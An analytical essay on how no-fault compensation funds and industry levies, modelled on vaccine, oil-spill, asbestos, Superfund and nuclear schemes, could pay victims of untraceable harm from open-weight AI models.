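Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby, within a day of a DTP vaccination in April 1992. Her parents filed a petition three years later, about a month after the government removed her seizure disorder from the table. A special master denied the claim, but the programme paid $126,800 towards the family's legal costs. The parents rejected the judgment and sued in Pennsylvania, arguing that Lederle's vaccine was badly designed.

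The 1986 Act protects a manufacturer from claims over a vaccine's side effects if the vaccine carried proper warnings and the side effects were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared". The family thought a court could still ask whether a safer design would have prevented the injury, as Georgia's highest court had read the Act in 2008.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a manufacturer could always have avoided a side effect by making a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient, so the word "unavoidable" has meaning only if courts take the vaccine's design as given. The decision bars every design-defect claim over a vaccine's side effects, even if another design would have been much safer.

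Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. She would have protected a manufacturer only if no feasible design could have eliminated the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. She worried that otherwise nobody would make manufacturers keep up with scientific progress. The majority relied on federal health agencies to do that.

Victims who have been through the programme can still sue over a contaminated batch or a missing warning. But a manufacturer that followed federal rules and warned the patient or her doctor is generally protected from warning claims unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of negligence, fraud, deliberate withholding of information or other unlawful conduct.

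A rule like the one in *Bruesewitz* would remove the most useful argument available to victims of an open-weight model. A model's design includes its training data, so nobody could sue a developer for leaving harmful material in that data, even though removing it can be a strong defence against malicious fine-tuning. Barring lawsuits over design is safer for vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration examines each one before it goes on sale. American law doesn't require comparable approval before a developer publishes a model's weights.

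### COVID-19 vaccines and the schemes with low approval rates

People injured by a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States must use a separate and much less generous scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 2005 for vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies. Manufacturers have almost complete immunity from lawsuits. Victims have one year to file a claim, and health department staff decide the case without a hearing. The scheme doesn't pay for lawyers, and a victim who loses can ask the department to reconsider but can't appeal to a court.

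By 1 June 2026, people had filed 14,152 claims over COVID-19 products, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The programme had decided 7,407, found 109 eligible and paid 60. Its approval rate was 1.5 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for recent petitions to the older programme.

The programme rejected most of the failed claims without assessing the medical evidence. It turned down 2,944 because it hadn't received the medical records it asked for, and 2,633 because they were filed late. Another 264 named no product or one it doesn't cover. Of the 1,566 claims it decided on the medical evidence, about 7 per cent succeeded. That rate is still low, partly because COVID-19 vaccines have no injury table, so claimants must prove direct causation with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence". Showing that the injury soon followed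 the vaccination isn't enough.

The health department plans to create an injury table for COVID-19 products. In July 2026, CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported that officials intended to propose the table in November and take comments until January 2027.

Britain pays people injured by vaccines a single fixed sum of £120,000, an amount ministers set in 2007. Claimants have to show that a vaccine probably caused the injury and left them at least 60 per cent disabled. Assessors have accepted that a COVID-19 vaccine harmed several hundred people who still received nothing because their disability was below 60 per cent. The threshold is harsh on people who fall just short of it, since someone assessed at 59 per cent gets nothing.

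COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a compensation scheme for 92 of them. Donors financed it through a charge on each dose. The scheme based payments on 12 times the country's annual GDP per person, adjusted for the severity of the injury, so the payment for the same injury was much larger in some countries than in others. Tran credits the scheme with reaching people in conflict zones and in countries whose courts barely function.

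| Scheme | What the victim must show | What she gets | Can she still sue the manufacturer? | Share of decided claims that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme | A listed injury in the right period, or causation | Her losses, with $250,000 at most for pain | Yes, if she rejects the judgment, but not over design | 74% of petitions filed 2006–2024 |
| US countermeasures programme | Direct causation, or a listed injury where a table exists | Uninsured medical costs and lost income | Almost never | 1.5% for COVID-19 products |
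| UK scheme | Causation and 60% disability | A fixed £120,000 | Yes | Roughly 2% for COVID-19 vaccines |
| COVAX scheme | Causation, and permanent impairment or death | A lump sum tied to national income | Not if she accepts payment | Comparable figures are hard to find |

All four schemes are no-fault, but their approval rates differ widely. The schemes cover different injuries, so the rates don't measure generosity alone. Still, if a legislature promised AI victims no-fault compensation, they would know little about their chances of being paid until it also set the standard of proof, the deadline for claims and who would collect the evidence.

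The British scheme also shows that a government can pay victims without taking away their right to sue. People who claimed that AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine had injured them sued the company in the High Court in London. The government had protected the company financially by agreeing to cover its legal liability for the vaccine.

### New Zealand's scheme for every accident

New Zealand went much further in 1974. Its Accident Compensation Corporation covers almost anyone in the country who suffers a physical injury by accident, including visitors, people who hurt themselves and victims of violent crime. Injuries from medical treatment, including vaccination, can also qualify. The corporation pays for treatment and, after the first week, 80 per cent of an injured worker's lost earnings up to a limit. In return, nobody can sue for compensation over an injury the scheme covers, though courts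 can still award punitive damages in extreme cases.

Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies, and taxes cover people who don't earn. The corporation sorts injuries by how they happened mainly to decide which account pays, so it has little need to identify who was responsible.

That makes the scheme unusually well suited to untraceable AI. Suppose someone in Auckland uses an altered open-weight model to take over a delivery robot, and it runs into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. She would get treatment and most of her lost wages without learning who did it, which model they used, or even whether AI was involved. The patient who suffers a stroke while hackers have shut down her hospital has a less certain claim, because the scheme generally excludes illness. She would have to qualify under its rules on treatment injuries, which cover some failures to treat a patient in time.

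The scheme would not cover the pensioner's $10,000 loss, though she could still sue for it. The teenager in the fake sexual pictures probably couldn't claim either, because New Zealand covers purely mental injury only in a few situations, such as after certain sexual crimes, and most of the listed crimes are physical. To copy this model, a country would also have to reorganise its whole injury law system, and harm from AI alone is a weak reason to do that.

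### Tran's proposal for supervised AI trials

Tran (2025) proposes a narrower version for regulatory sandboxes in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*. In a sandbox, a government lets selected firms test new products on real people under supervision and suspends some of the usual rules. The firms normally remain liable for harm to others. Tran thinks victims are still poorly protected, because the suspended rules may remove the grounds for a negligence claim and because opaque AI systems make it hard to show who was responsible.

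Under the proposal, a publicly funded scheme would pay people injured in these trials, without proof of negligence or a product defect. Tran gives four reasons:

- the state designs and supervises the trial, so it helps to create the risk;
- victims would avoid the problem of proving fault inside an opaque system;
- small firms, especially in poorer countries, could take part without risking ruin;
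- a reliable way to get paid would make the public more willing to trust the trials.

The first reason is the most distinctive, but supervising an activity doesn't by itself oblige the state to compensate the people it harms. Governments license drivers and inspect restaurants without paying for every crash or case of food poisoning. The argument is stronger where the state has suspended a rule that would have protected the victim, because she then bears a risk that officials chose to allow.

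The short paper does not settle the main design questions, including whether the scheme would replace lawsuits or operate alongside them, and how governments and firms would divide the cost. Tran does suggest that the scheme could complement strict liability.

A sandbox also avoids the problem that open weights create, because the regulator knows which firms are participating, what they are testing and when. If somebody gets hurt, there is little doubt about which firm to approach, and if the trial goes badly, the regulator can stop it. A developer that publishes a model's weights during a trial can't effectively end the trial, because copies would keep running outside it. The scheme could reasonably cover a hospital's supervised test of an open-weight model, but it would have to exclude what people outside the trial did with the same weights.

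Tran is more wary of using public money in the 2026 paper *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. Tran argues that private companies drive most AI development for profit, and that their products aren't clearly public goods in the way vaccines are. If the state pays for the harm, the public takes the losses while the companies keep the profits. This is not an objection to payment without fault, which many scholars support for AI. Tran also fears that countries might compete to attract AI firms by offering ever weaker rules.

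Suppose a company expects to earn $30 million from a new agent that will cause $40 million of harm to strangers, and nobody else benefits. The company will drop the agent if it has to pay for the harm, but release it if taxpayers pay, leaving society $10 million worse off.

Tran makes exceptions for sandboxes, public-private partnerships and AI that governments deploy themselves, so the two papers are consistent. The objection applies fully to the countermeasures programme's reliance on general government spending. It applies less to the older vaccine programme, where the tax falls on the product that causes the injuries. It is also somewhat weaker for open-weight models than Tran's general argument suggests, because researchers, small firms and users all benefit from free weights. That could justify some public contribution, but it doesn't show that taxpayers should bear the whole cost for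 a large company that releases models to attract customers to its paid services.

### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

The teacher in the flu example has strong evidence of which vaccine was given, because the 1986 Act requires whoever gives a covered vaccine to record the date, the manufacturer and the batch number. The pensioner can't even prove that a model produced the voice.

If a patient with a weak immune system develops measles after vaccination, a laboratory test may distinguish the vaccine's virus from the wild one. When the test is inconclusive, the table covers an illness that began within 12 months of vaccination. A watermark could in principle identify the AI model that produced an output, but people who run downloaded models can leave it out. Timing would not identify the model either, since a thief may use it on the day of its release or five years later.

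The number of products and injuries also matters. The US programme covers 16 types of vaccine and lists 14 injuries, while open-weight models have far more public variants and people can use them for fraud, hacking, sexual abuse and much else. Vaccine officials know that manufacturers distributed roughly 5.65 billion doses from 2006 to 2024, so they can estimate how often injuries follow vaccination. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

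A deeper difference is that vaccine injuries normally involve no wrongdoing. Even when the manufacturer, the nurse and the patient all behave well, a small number of people will still get hurt. The state has usually recommended the vaccine, partly because vaccinated people protect others, and this gives everyone a reason to look after the few who are injured. The pensioner was robbed by a thief and hadn't accepted a risk for anyone's benefit. There may be good reasons to compensate her, but they are closer to the reasons for compensating crime victims.

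The comparison works best for accidents where the model is known. If a hospital's open-weight diagnostic system harms a small share of patients despite careful testing, officials could record who used it, study the injuries and compensate patients without having to prove fault. But those patients can already identify the hospital and its supplier, so they need the scheme much less than victims of untraceable harm do.

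### What a developer would owe in return

In 1986, vaccine manufacturers accepted a tax on their products and continued close federal regulation in exchange for legal protection, because lawsuits threatened to drive them out of business. Open-weight developers are under much less pressure, since most victims can't identify the model and have weak claims even when they can. A legislature that offered developers protection today could expect little in return, because they mostly have that protection already. The offer would be much more valuable to them in a state that had adopted strict liability for catastrophic harm.

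The vaccine rules suggest that a fair scheme would require more than money from developers, and would make their legal protection conditional on their conduct. A developer might have to test the model with its safeguards removed, give the results to a regulator before release, and report any misuse it learned about later. It might also have to keep the technical records that investigators need to recognise the model or its output. It would lose its protection if it hid a bad result. For example, if a company knew from a test that its model could shut down hospital networks and concealed the test, the fund would pay the injured patients and then sue the company for the full amount.

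Legal protection is harder to justify when someone did wrong but can't be found. Vaccine injuries usually involve no wrongdoing, so shielding the manufacturer doesn't usually let a guilty party escape. After an attack on a hospital, the attacker should remain fully liable, and a fund should keep its right to pursue him. The developer didn't carry out the attack, but its carelessness may have made the attack easier, and it may be the only defendant the patient can reach.

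She might still benefit from giving up her claim against the developer. Suppose her losses are $800,000 and she has a 5 per cent chance of recovering them after years in court. Her claim is worth $40,000 on average, before legal fees. A scheme that reliably paid her $400,000 would leave her far better off, even though it covered only half her loss.

The pensioner would be worse off under the same bargain if the fund paid only for physical injury, as the US vaccine programme does, while the law protected developers from every kind of claim. She would lose her slim chance of winning against the speech company and receive nothing in return. A legislature can avoid this by protecting developers only from claims for losses that the fund pays for. It could also keep the right to sue, as Britain does, which would cost developers little as long as claims like hers keep failing.

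## Levies: who pays into a fund and how much

The US vaccine programme pays claims from a tax on every dose, so it doesn't have to charge a claim to any one manufacturer. A fund for victims of untraceable AI could raise money the same way, but a downloaded model has no equivalent of a dose. A legislature would have to tax something else, such as developers' revenue, downloads or computer rentals, and each choice would make different companies pay.

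### How a levy divides a bill

Most levies use some version of one formula:

*payer's charge = the fund's yearly need × (payer's base ÷ all payers' bases added together)*

The base is the quantity used by law to calculate each company's share of the levy, such as tonnes of oil or insurance premiums. If a fund needs $60 million this year and a company accounts for a tenth of the base, the company owes $6 million.

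Suppose only two companies share the $60 million, one with nine million customers and the other with one million. A flat charge would cost each of them $30 million. An activity-based charge, measured by customer numbers, would cost the larger company $54 million and the smaller one $6 million. If officials expect the smaller company to cause six times as much harm per customer, a risk-priced charge would count each of its customers six times. The companies would then split the bill nine to six, with the larger paying $36 million and the smaller $24 million. If the smaller company halved its risk, it would pay $15 million of the same bill. That saving gives it a reason to reduce risk, but only if officials can measure risk well enough to notice the change.

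A fund can collect money before harm happens or afterwards. Britain's Pension Protection Fund, which supports pensioners when an employer becomes insolvent and leaves its pension scheme without enough money, collects in advance. It now has a £14 billion reserve, so about 5,000 conventional schemes will pay nothing in 2026–27, according to mallowstreet's *PPF's zero levy for 2026-27 welcomed by industry*. The fund will still collect a risk-based charge from a small group of schemes that have replaced an employer's usual backing with another arrangement.

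Collecting levies after harm occurs avoids tying up money that victims may never need, and lets officials know how much they need to raise. But some of the companies that should pay may have closed by then. An AI fund that collected in advance would start with no reserve and no history of claims from which to set the first year's charge.

### Oil companies that pay for unidentified ships

A tanker can pollute a coastline and leave before anyone sees it. Under international treaties, the shipowner is liable first, usually without proof of carelessness, but only up to a limit. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay when the damage exceeds that limit, or when the owner isn't liable or can't pay. The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) reports more than 150 incidents in over 45 years and up to $1 billion in available compensation.

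Companies that receive oil, not shipowners, pay into the IOPC Funds. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year pays a charge per tonne (IOPC Funds, 2025). Governments report how much each one received. The oil counts each time it comes ashore after a sea voyage, wherever it was loaded.

The main fund set four charges totalling £34.5 million, due by 1 March 2026. The last column shows what a company would owe if it had received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years.

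| What the charge pays for | Total | Year of oil receipts | Rate per tonne | Charge on 10 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs and smaller claims | £8 million | 2024 | 0.55p | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, 2018 | £6.5 million | 2017 | 0.42p | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* spill, 2023 | £5 million | 2022 | 0.35p | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, 2024 | £15 million | 2023 | 1.04p | £104,126 |

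The company would pay £236,073 in all, a tiny fraction of the value of 10 million tonnes of oil. For a large spill, the fund charges companies based on the oil they received in the year before the spill. A company therefore can't lower its share by importing less afterward, but it may get a bill in 2026 for oil it received in 2017.

The fund returns what it doesn't spend, sometimes much later. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, the fund collected £118 million from oil receivers, then gave back £51.2 million in 2012 and 2014.

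This system can pay for a spill even when nobody finds the ship, as long as claimants show that the oil came from one. In February 2021, oil reached the coast of Israel. Investigators were sure it came from a tanker but couldn't say which one. The funds' governing bodies accepted that it was a "mystery spill", and Lloyd's List reported that this obliged the funds to cover clean-up costs and economic damage up to $295 million. The fund collected £7 million for the incident from companies that had received oil in 2020, regardless of fault.

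An equivalent fund for AI would pay whenever an open-weight model had probably caused the harm, even if nobody could identify which one. AI companies would still find a levy harder to accept than oil receivers do, because oil receivers all depend on tankers, while AI companies depend much less on one another's models.

Payment under the oil system is uneven between countries. IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026) shows that India accounted for 17.27 per cent of the oil, Japan for 9.95 per cent and South Korea for 9.83 per cent. When a smaller supplementary fund set its first charge in 2006, Japan had nearly 32 per cent of the oil on which the charge was based. The rules capped Japan's share of the charge at 20 per cent and made companies in other countries pay the difference. The cap ended once more countries had joined and the total amount of oil had grown.

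Governments sometimes have to pay. In the main fund, each company owes its own contribution, and its government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay. In the supplementary fund, if a country's companies pay for less than a million tonnes of contributing oil, its government must pay for the difference. Ten countries fell below that level in 2024 (IOPC Funds, 2026). Collection isn't perfect even though governments report the payers' names. In November 2025, the funds' members adopted resolutions on missing oil reports and unpaid contributions (IOPC Funds, 2025).

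### Insurers that pay for lost policies

Mesothelioma is a cancer that usually appears decades after a person breathes asbestos dust. A man who worked in a British shipyard in 1975 might fall ill in 2025, long after the yard has closed, when no one can trace its insurer. Since 2014, a last-resort scheme has paid people in his position. Companies that sell employers' liability insurance today fund it.

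To qualify, a claimant needs a diagnosis, proof of where they worked and a witness statement about how the exposure happened. They must also search a register of old insurance policies and show that they can't bring a civil claim. The scheme covers only exposure that resulted from an employer's negligence. It pays a fixed sum that depends on the claimant's age at diagnosis. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Annual Review 2024-2025* reports that the average payment that year was about £137,000 and the scheme had paid £335.1 million to 2,290 people since it began.

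Officials set the levy for the Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme by estimating the year's costs and subtracting any money left over. For 2024–25 they expected to spend £29.1 million and had £0.5 million left over, so they charged insurers £28.6 million. For 2025–26 the levy is £24 million, as the minister, Stephen Timms, announced in *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme Levy 2025-26*. Insurers split the levy in proportion to their market share, so one with a tenth of the market pays £2.4 million.

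A subsidiary of the Motor Insurers' Bureau collects the levy for the diffuse mesothelioma payment scheme. The levy is not supposed to exceed 3 per cent of the employers' liability market in any year, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse mesothelioma payment scheme annual review 2022 to 2023*.

An insurer that opened in 2015 has to help pay for asbestos exposure that happened before it existed. That is hard to justify if a levy should fall on whoever caused the harm. It makes more sense as a collective debt, since the industry took premiums for policies that nobody can now find, though the new insurer received none of them. The insurer will probably pass the cost to its customers, including employers who have never handled asbestos.

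Open weights would create the same kind of debt, because a model can go on circulating after its developer has closed. If a start-up releases a voice model in 2027 and fails in 2029, someone may still be using the model for fraud in 2035. A fund that charged developers by current market share would make companies that had no part in the release pay for those frauds.

### Taxes on chemicals and oil

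The American Superfund programme, created in 1980, cleans up polluted land but does not compensate people whom the pollution made ill. A company connected with a polluted site, such as its owner or a firm that dumped waste there, can be liable for the clean-up even if it wasn't careless and even if the dumping happened before the law existed. A trust fund pays when those companies have disappeared or have no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) calls the costs that fall on the government "orphan shares".

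The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Incentives for Negotiating Superfund Settlements* gives an example with ten liable parties. If one is insolvent, its share, called the orphan share, is a tenth of the estimated cost. On a $50 million clean-up, that would be $5 million. The government can make the nine solvent parties pay it, because each is liable for the whole cost. It can also waive some or all of the $5 million if they agree to do the clean-up.

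A court could divide an orphan share of AI harm in the same way if it had already found several companies liable, such as a hospital, its software supplier and a bankrupt model developer. But the pensioner's whole claim is an orphan share, because the court has no liable companies to divide it among.

Two taxes now help finance the trust fund. The petroleum tax is 18 cents a barrel in 2026, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). The chemicals tax ranges from $0.44 to $9.74 a ton, depending on the substance. It covers 42 basic chemicals that manufacturers use to make many others, so the government does not have to tax thousands of finished products. Importers pay tax on products made from these chemicals.

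The Superfund taxes are charges on a company's activity, owed whether or not it has polluted. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025) describes the debate over whether they are fair. Supporters see the taxes as a way to make likely polluters contribute before they go bankrupt. Critics reply that a company can pay both the tax and the cleanup costs of its own site, which together exceed the damage it caused.

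From 1986 to 1995, Congress taxed corporate income above $2 million at 0.12 per cent to help fund chemical cleanup. A bank with $102 million of taxable income would have owed $120,000 towards cleaning up chemicals it had never used. A levy on all large technology companies would raise the same objection, that some of the companies paying had no part in the harm.

A levy also needs continuing political support. The original Superfund taxes expired at the end of 1995, and the government had spent the revenue by late 2003. General taxes paid most of the cost until Congress revived two of the Superfund taxes in 2021 and 2022. The chemicals tax is due to expire again in 2031. In February 2026, Republicans in both chambers reintroduced a bill to repeal the petroleum tax (Borst 2026, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*).

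Officials have also forecast revenue from the two taxes poorly. For the 2024 budget year, they first expected about $2.5 billion and later cut the estimate to about $1.2 billion. For 2025, the environmental regulator expected $2.17 billion, but the quarterly receipts listed in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* add up to about $1.6 billion. Companies have measured oil and chemical output for generations, but officials trying to predict next year's downloads of AI models would have much less data.

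### A bill for every reactor

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes the owners of American nuclear plants share the cost of a serious accident. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all the covered reactors pay towards the rest, including those whose own reactors had no accident.

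The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported 95 covered reactors, whose owners could each owe up to $158 million per reactor for one accident. If an accident caused $3 billion of damage, insurance would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay the remaining $2.5 billion, or about $26.3 million per reactor. An owner with four reactors would owe about $105 million, wherever the accident happened.

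If the operators of all 95 reactors paid the maximum, they would raise $15 billion on top of the insurance. A surcharge of up to 5 per cent could bring the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. According to the NRC, Congress would then have to decide whether victims needed more help.

Price-Anderson relies on reactor owners' promises to pay after an accident instead of building a reserve beforehand. This avoids leaving money idle, but it depends on every owner being able to pay when required. That is reasonable for reactors, because there are only 95, the government licenses all of them and owners can't quickly move them abroad. A developer of open-weight models could close, move or turn out to have no assets, so a government would probably want a deposit or bank guarantee before relying on the developer's promise.

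### Plans for sharing losses among AI companies

*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a version of Price-Anderson for AI. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, instead draws on the state associations that pay policyholders when an American insurer fails. If a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

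In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200 billion catastrophe, the developer could pay only $5 billion. Under Friedman's plan, the other companies would owe the remaining $195 billion, and a company that accounted for a fifth of their combined risk would owe $39 billion. The companies might be unable to pay the full amount, but if they raised $95 billion, the victims would get 50 cents on the dollar instead of 2.5 cents.

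Friedman expects companies that share one another's losses to check one another's safety. They might fund joint research, agree on outside audits or set up a mutual insurer that charges safer members less. To discourage recklessness, the other companies would normally pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. Friedman would allow exceptions where that company's collapse would make everyone less safe, for example by letting a less careful rival buy its technology. The other companies' payments could then be loans.

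But a court must first hold a company liable, and Friedman acknowledges that the plan would lose its force if courts rarely did so. If an unknown person used an open-weight model to attack a hospital, and the developer had taken reasonable care, the other companies would have no unpaid judgment to cover and would owe an injured patient nothing.

A legislature could close part of that gap by combining Friedman's plan with the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which covers catastrophic misuse of released weights. Other companies would pay whatever the liable developer couldn't. Victims would still have to identify the model. To remove that requirement, the law would have to treat the unknown attacker as if he were a bankrupt member of the industry. The other companies would then pay from the first dollar, without the assurance that the wrongdoer had already lost everything. To help the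 pensioner, the plan would also have to cover harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes collecting money before any harm happens. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover losses too large for private insurers. Trout objects to how the US government once set nuclear plants' fees for a similar guarantee. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running a safer one.

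Trout would measure a training run by its "effective compute", the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer's methods use them. Each year, a survey of experts would estimate how likely a model of a given size is to cause various disasters, and a government agency would estimate the damage. For example, if the experts estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $50 million.

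The developers would be among the experts surveyed, and they would want to keep the estimates low. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 10 per cent will choose "one in a thousand" and 25 per cent do, those who chose it earn a bonus. The method works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers. Officials could also ignore a developer's own answers when they set its fee.

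Basing the fee on the size of the training run is a problem for open-weight models, because two developers who train equally large models could owe the same amount even if one publishes its model and the other keeps it private. Officials could fix this by adding a fee at release, with a separate survey question about what might happen once anyone could alter the model. Developers of small models might still owe nothing, since a model like the speech model in the pensioner's case probably wouldn't reach any threshold meant for disasters.

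Trout also recommends spending the fees on safety research, with the government adding more money to projects that several developers support. That research may prevent some harm, but money spent on it can't also compensate victims. If research used up the fees, compensation would have to come from general taxation.

Afroze proposes a more conventional way to pay claims, in which members of an industry's mutual pool would contribute according to how many people their AI systems affect. They would get discounts for safety measures such as audits and human oversight. The formula would be public, so members could calculate how much each improvement would save them. A pool could suspend cover for members that ignored the rules.

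For large losses, Afroze copies the arrangements that shipowners' clubs use. One industry's pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together would pay from $50 million to $500 million, and outside insurers would cover anything above that. For a $200 million claim against a hospital system, the healthcare pool would pay the first $50 million and all the pools would share the other $150 million.

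Trout has since moved in a similar direction. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research.

### What to count when the weights are free

None of these plans resolves how to charge a levy on a model that its developer gives away. Six possible bases for the levy would each charge different companies and leave out different kinds of harm.

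| Base | Who would pay | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Companies that sell AI locally, mostly with closed models | Foreign and non-commercial developers who earn nothing locally |
| Training compute | Developers of the largest models | Small models, including many that clone voices |
| Downloads | Developers of popular open-weight models | Copies that people pass on privately |
| Hosting | Sites that share models | File-sharing networks and sites abroad |
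| Cloud computing | Firms that rent out computers, and through them their customers | Models that people run on their own machines |
| AI hardware | Buyers of specialised chips | Chips already sold, or bought abroad |

A levy based on revenue is the easiest to check, because companies already report revenue to tax authorities, and it roughly matches their ability to pay. But revenue has little to do with untraceable harm, since the companies that earn most from AI tend to keep their weights private and hold records of who used their models. Large technology companies could also argue for years about how much of their income comes from AI.

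Officials could collect a charge on training compute before a developer releases a model, but they would have to rely on records from the developer or its cloud provider. The charge applies equally to closed and open models. Developers can easily avoid it by starting from someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes a large Chinese model may use less than a hundredth of the computing that went into the original and would owe very little.

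Download counts are the closest measure of what an open-weight developer puts into circulation, but a careful company may download the same file a thousand times for a thousand servers, and a criminal may download it once and share it with a hundred others. Download counts are also easy to inflate. If the levy were 33 cents per download, a rival could use a program to download a developer's model a million times and add $330,000 to the developer's bill. Officials would have to filter out automated and repeated downloads and defend their method in court.

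Altered copies further complicate a levy based on downloads. If Alibaba had to pay for downloads of every altered version of its Qwen models, it would be paying for changes that other people made. Charging each modifier instead would mean sending thousands of small bills to students and hobbyists.

Sites that host models are few and easy to find. They could collect a charge from developers, including foreign ones, and refuse to host those that don't pay. But uploaders might then move to file-sharing networks, where nobody keeps records or removes dangerous models.

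A charge on cloud computing or chips works more like the oil levy. A port can count the oil that comes ashore without knowing where it came from or which ship may leak, and a cloud provider can add a charge to a customer's bill without asking who developed the model. If a country's businesses spent $66 billion a year on renting AI computers, a charge of 0.5 per cent would raise $330 million. A start-up that spent $2 million would pay $10,000. The charge would also apply to foreign models whenever someone ran them on a local provider's machines.

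Nearly everyone who pays a charge on cloud computing or chips would be innocent, including researchers who never use an open-weight model. A thief with a home computer would pay nothing under a cloud charge, but might pay a little under a charge on chips. Many European countries already accept this kind of rough justice by adding a small charge to phones and storage devices to pay musicians and authors for private copying that nobody can track.

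A legislature could combine different levy bases. For example, it could tax computing to cover harms that nobody can connect to a model, and charge developers for harms where investigators can at least identify the model. This would require two sets of accounts, but developers would have less reason to complain about paying for one another's releases.

### How three firms would split $330 million

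Suppose a fund needs $330 million a year, a little over a third of the AI-related losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Firm A earns $20 billion from closed models. Firm B earns $2 billion, and its open-weight models have 600 million downloads. Firm C is abroad and has no local revenue, but its models have 400 million downloads.

| Firm | Charge by revenue | Charge by downloads | Half by each |
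|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 million | Nothing | $150 million |
| B | $30 million | $198 million | $114 million |
| C | Nothing | $132 million, perhaps uncollectable | $66 million, perhaps uncollectable |

If the levy is based on revenue, A and B each pay 1.5 per cent of what they earn. A would object that it pays ten times as much as B, although its models cannot be downloaded and its customers leave records. Motor insurers could make a similar complaint about uninsured drivers, but their honest customers share the roads with those drivers, while A's best customers may never use an open-weight model.

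If the levy is charged by downloads, B pays almost 10 per cent of its revenue and A pays nothing. B would object that many of those downloads went to researchers and small businesses, who benefit from them and harm nobody, and that some may have gone to A. It would also point out that closed models can cause untraceable harm too, for example when someone uses a stolen account, and that A pays nothing towards the cost of that harm.

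Both firms have a point, and a risk-priced charge would resolve part of the disagreement. It could count a download of a voice-cloning model more heavily than a download of a weather-forecasting model. If experts gave B's models an average weight of one and C's a weight of three, the split would be 600 to 1,200, and B would owe $110 million while C owed $220 million. This would be fairer to B in principle, but two-thirds of the fund's income would then have to come from C, the firm least likely to pay.

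### Small developers and unpaid bills

At 33 cents a download, a university laboratory would owe $660,000 for a model downloaded two million times. Most laboratories would stop publishing models rather than pay that, so a download levy needs an exemption. The oil funds exempt companies that receive 150,000 tonnes of oil or less, and in 2002 Congress removed cleanup liability for people who had sent only very small amounts of waste to a Superfund site.

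An AI fund could exempt each developer's first 10 million downloads and charge only for the rest. If it charged for every download once a developer passed 10 million, a single extra download would trigger a bill of $3.3 million. The fund would have to count related companies' downloads together, since a large developer could otherwise avoid the levy by publishing its models through dozens of small subsidiaries.

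Exempting non-commercial developers altogether would protect universities and volunteers, but a non-commercial model can do as much damage as a commercial one, and a company might avoid the levy by releasing its models through a friendly charity. The fund could still pay victims of exempt models. If those models caused a fifth of the losses, the remaining payers would have to contribute 25 per cent more than the losses caused by their own models.

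The fund also needs a way to handle C's $132 million share if C doesn't pay. It could give each victim 60 cents on the dollar, which would be simple but would defeat much of the fund's purpose. It could charge B the whole $330 million, which would raise B's bill to 55 cents a download, or 16.5 per cent of its revenue. It could charge the missing amount to A, or to the cloud providers and hosting sites that handle C's models. Or the government could pay, as governments of countries with few oil companies do in the supplementary oil fund, although under the EU's product liability directive, compensation schemes should preferably not use public revenue.

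Making B pay for C is the worst of these choices, because B would be paying for a competitor that had gained an advantage by staying out of reach. A charge on hosting or computing would be a better way to fill the gap, since it would raise money from some of the business that C's models create in the country. The government could lend the fund money while it collected the charge, but it would have to say in advance who would repay the loan if the charge raised too little. Otherwise taxpayers would probably cover the shortfall, as they did when the Superfund taxes expired.

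A catastrophe could produce a shortfall thousands of times larger. No plausible yearly levy would cover Ramakrishnan's $200 billion disaster. At $330 million a year, collecting that much would take about 600 years. A fund for ordinary frauds and injuries should probably limit what it pays for any one event, with a separate arrangement for anything bigger.

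## Deciding claims when the model cannot be identified

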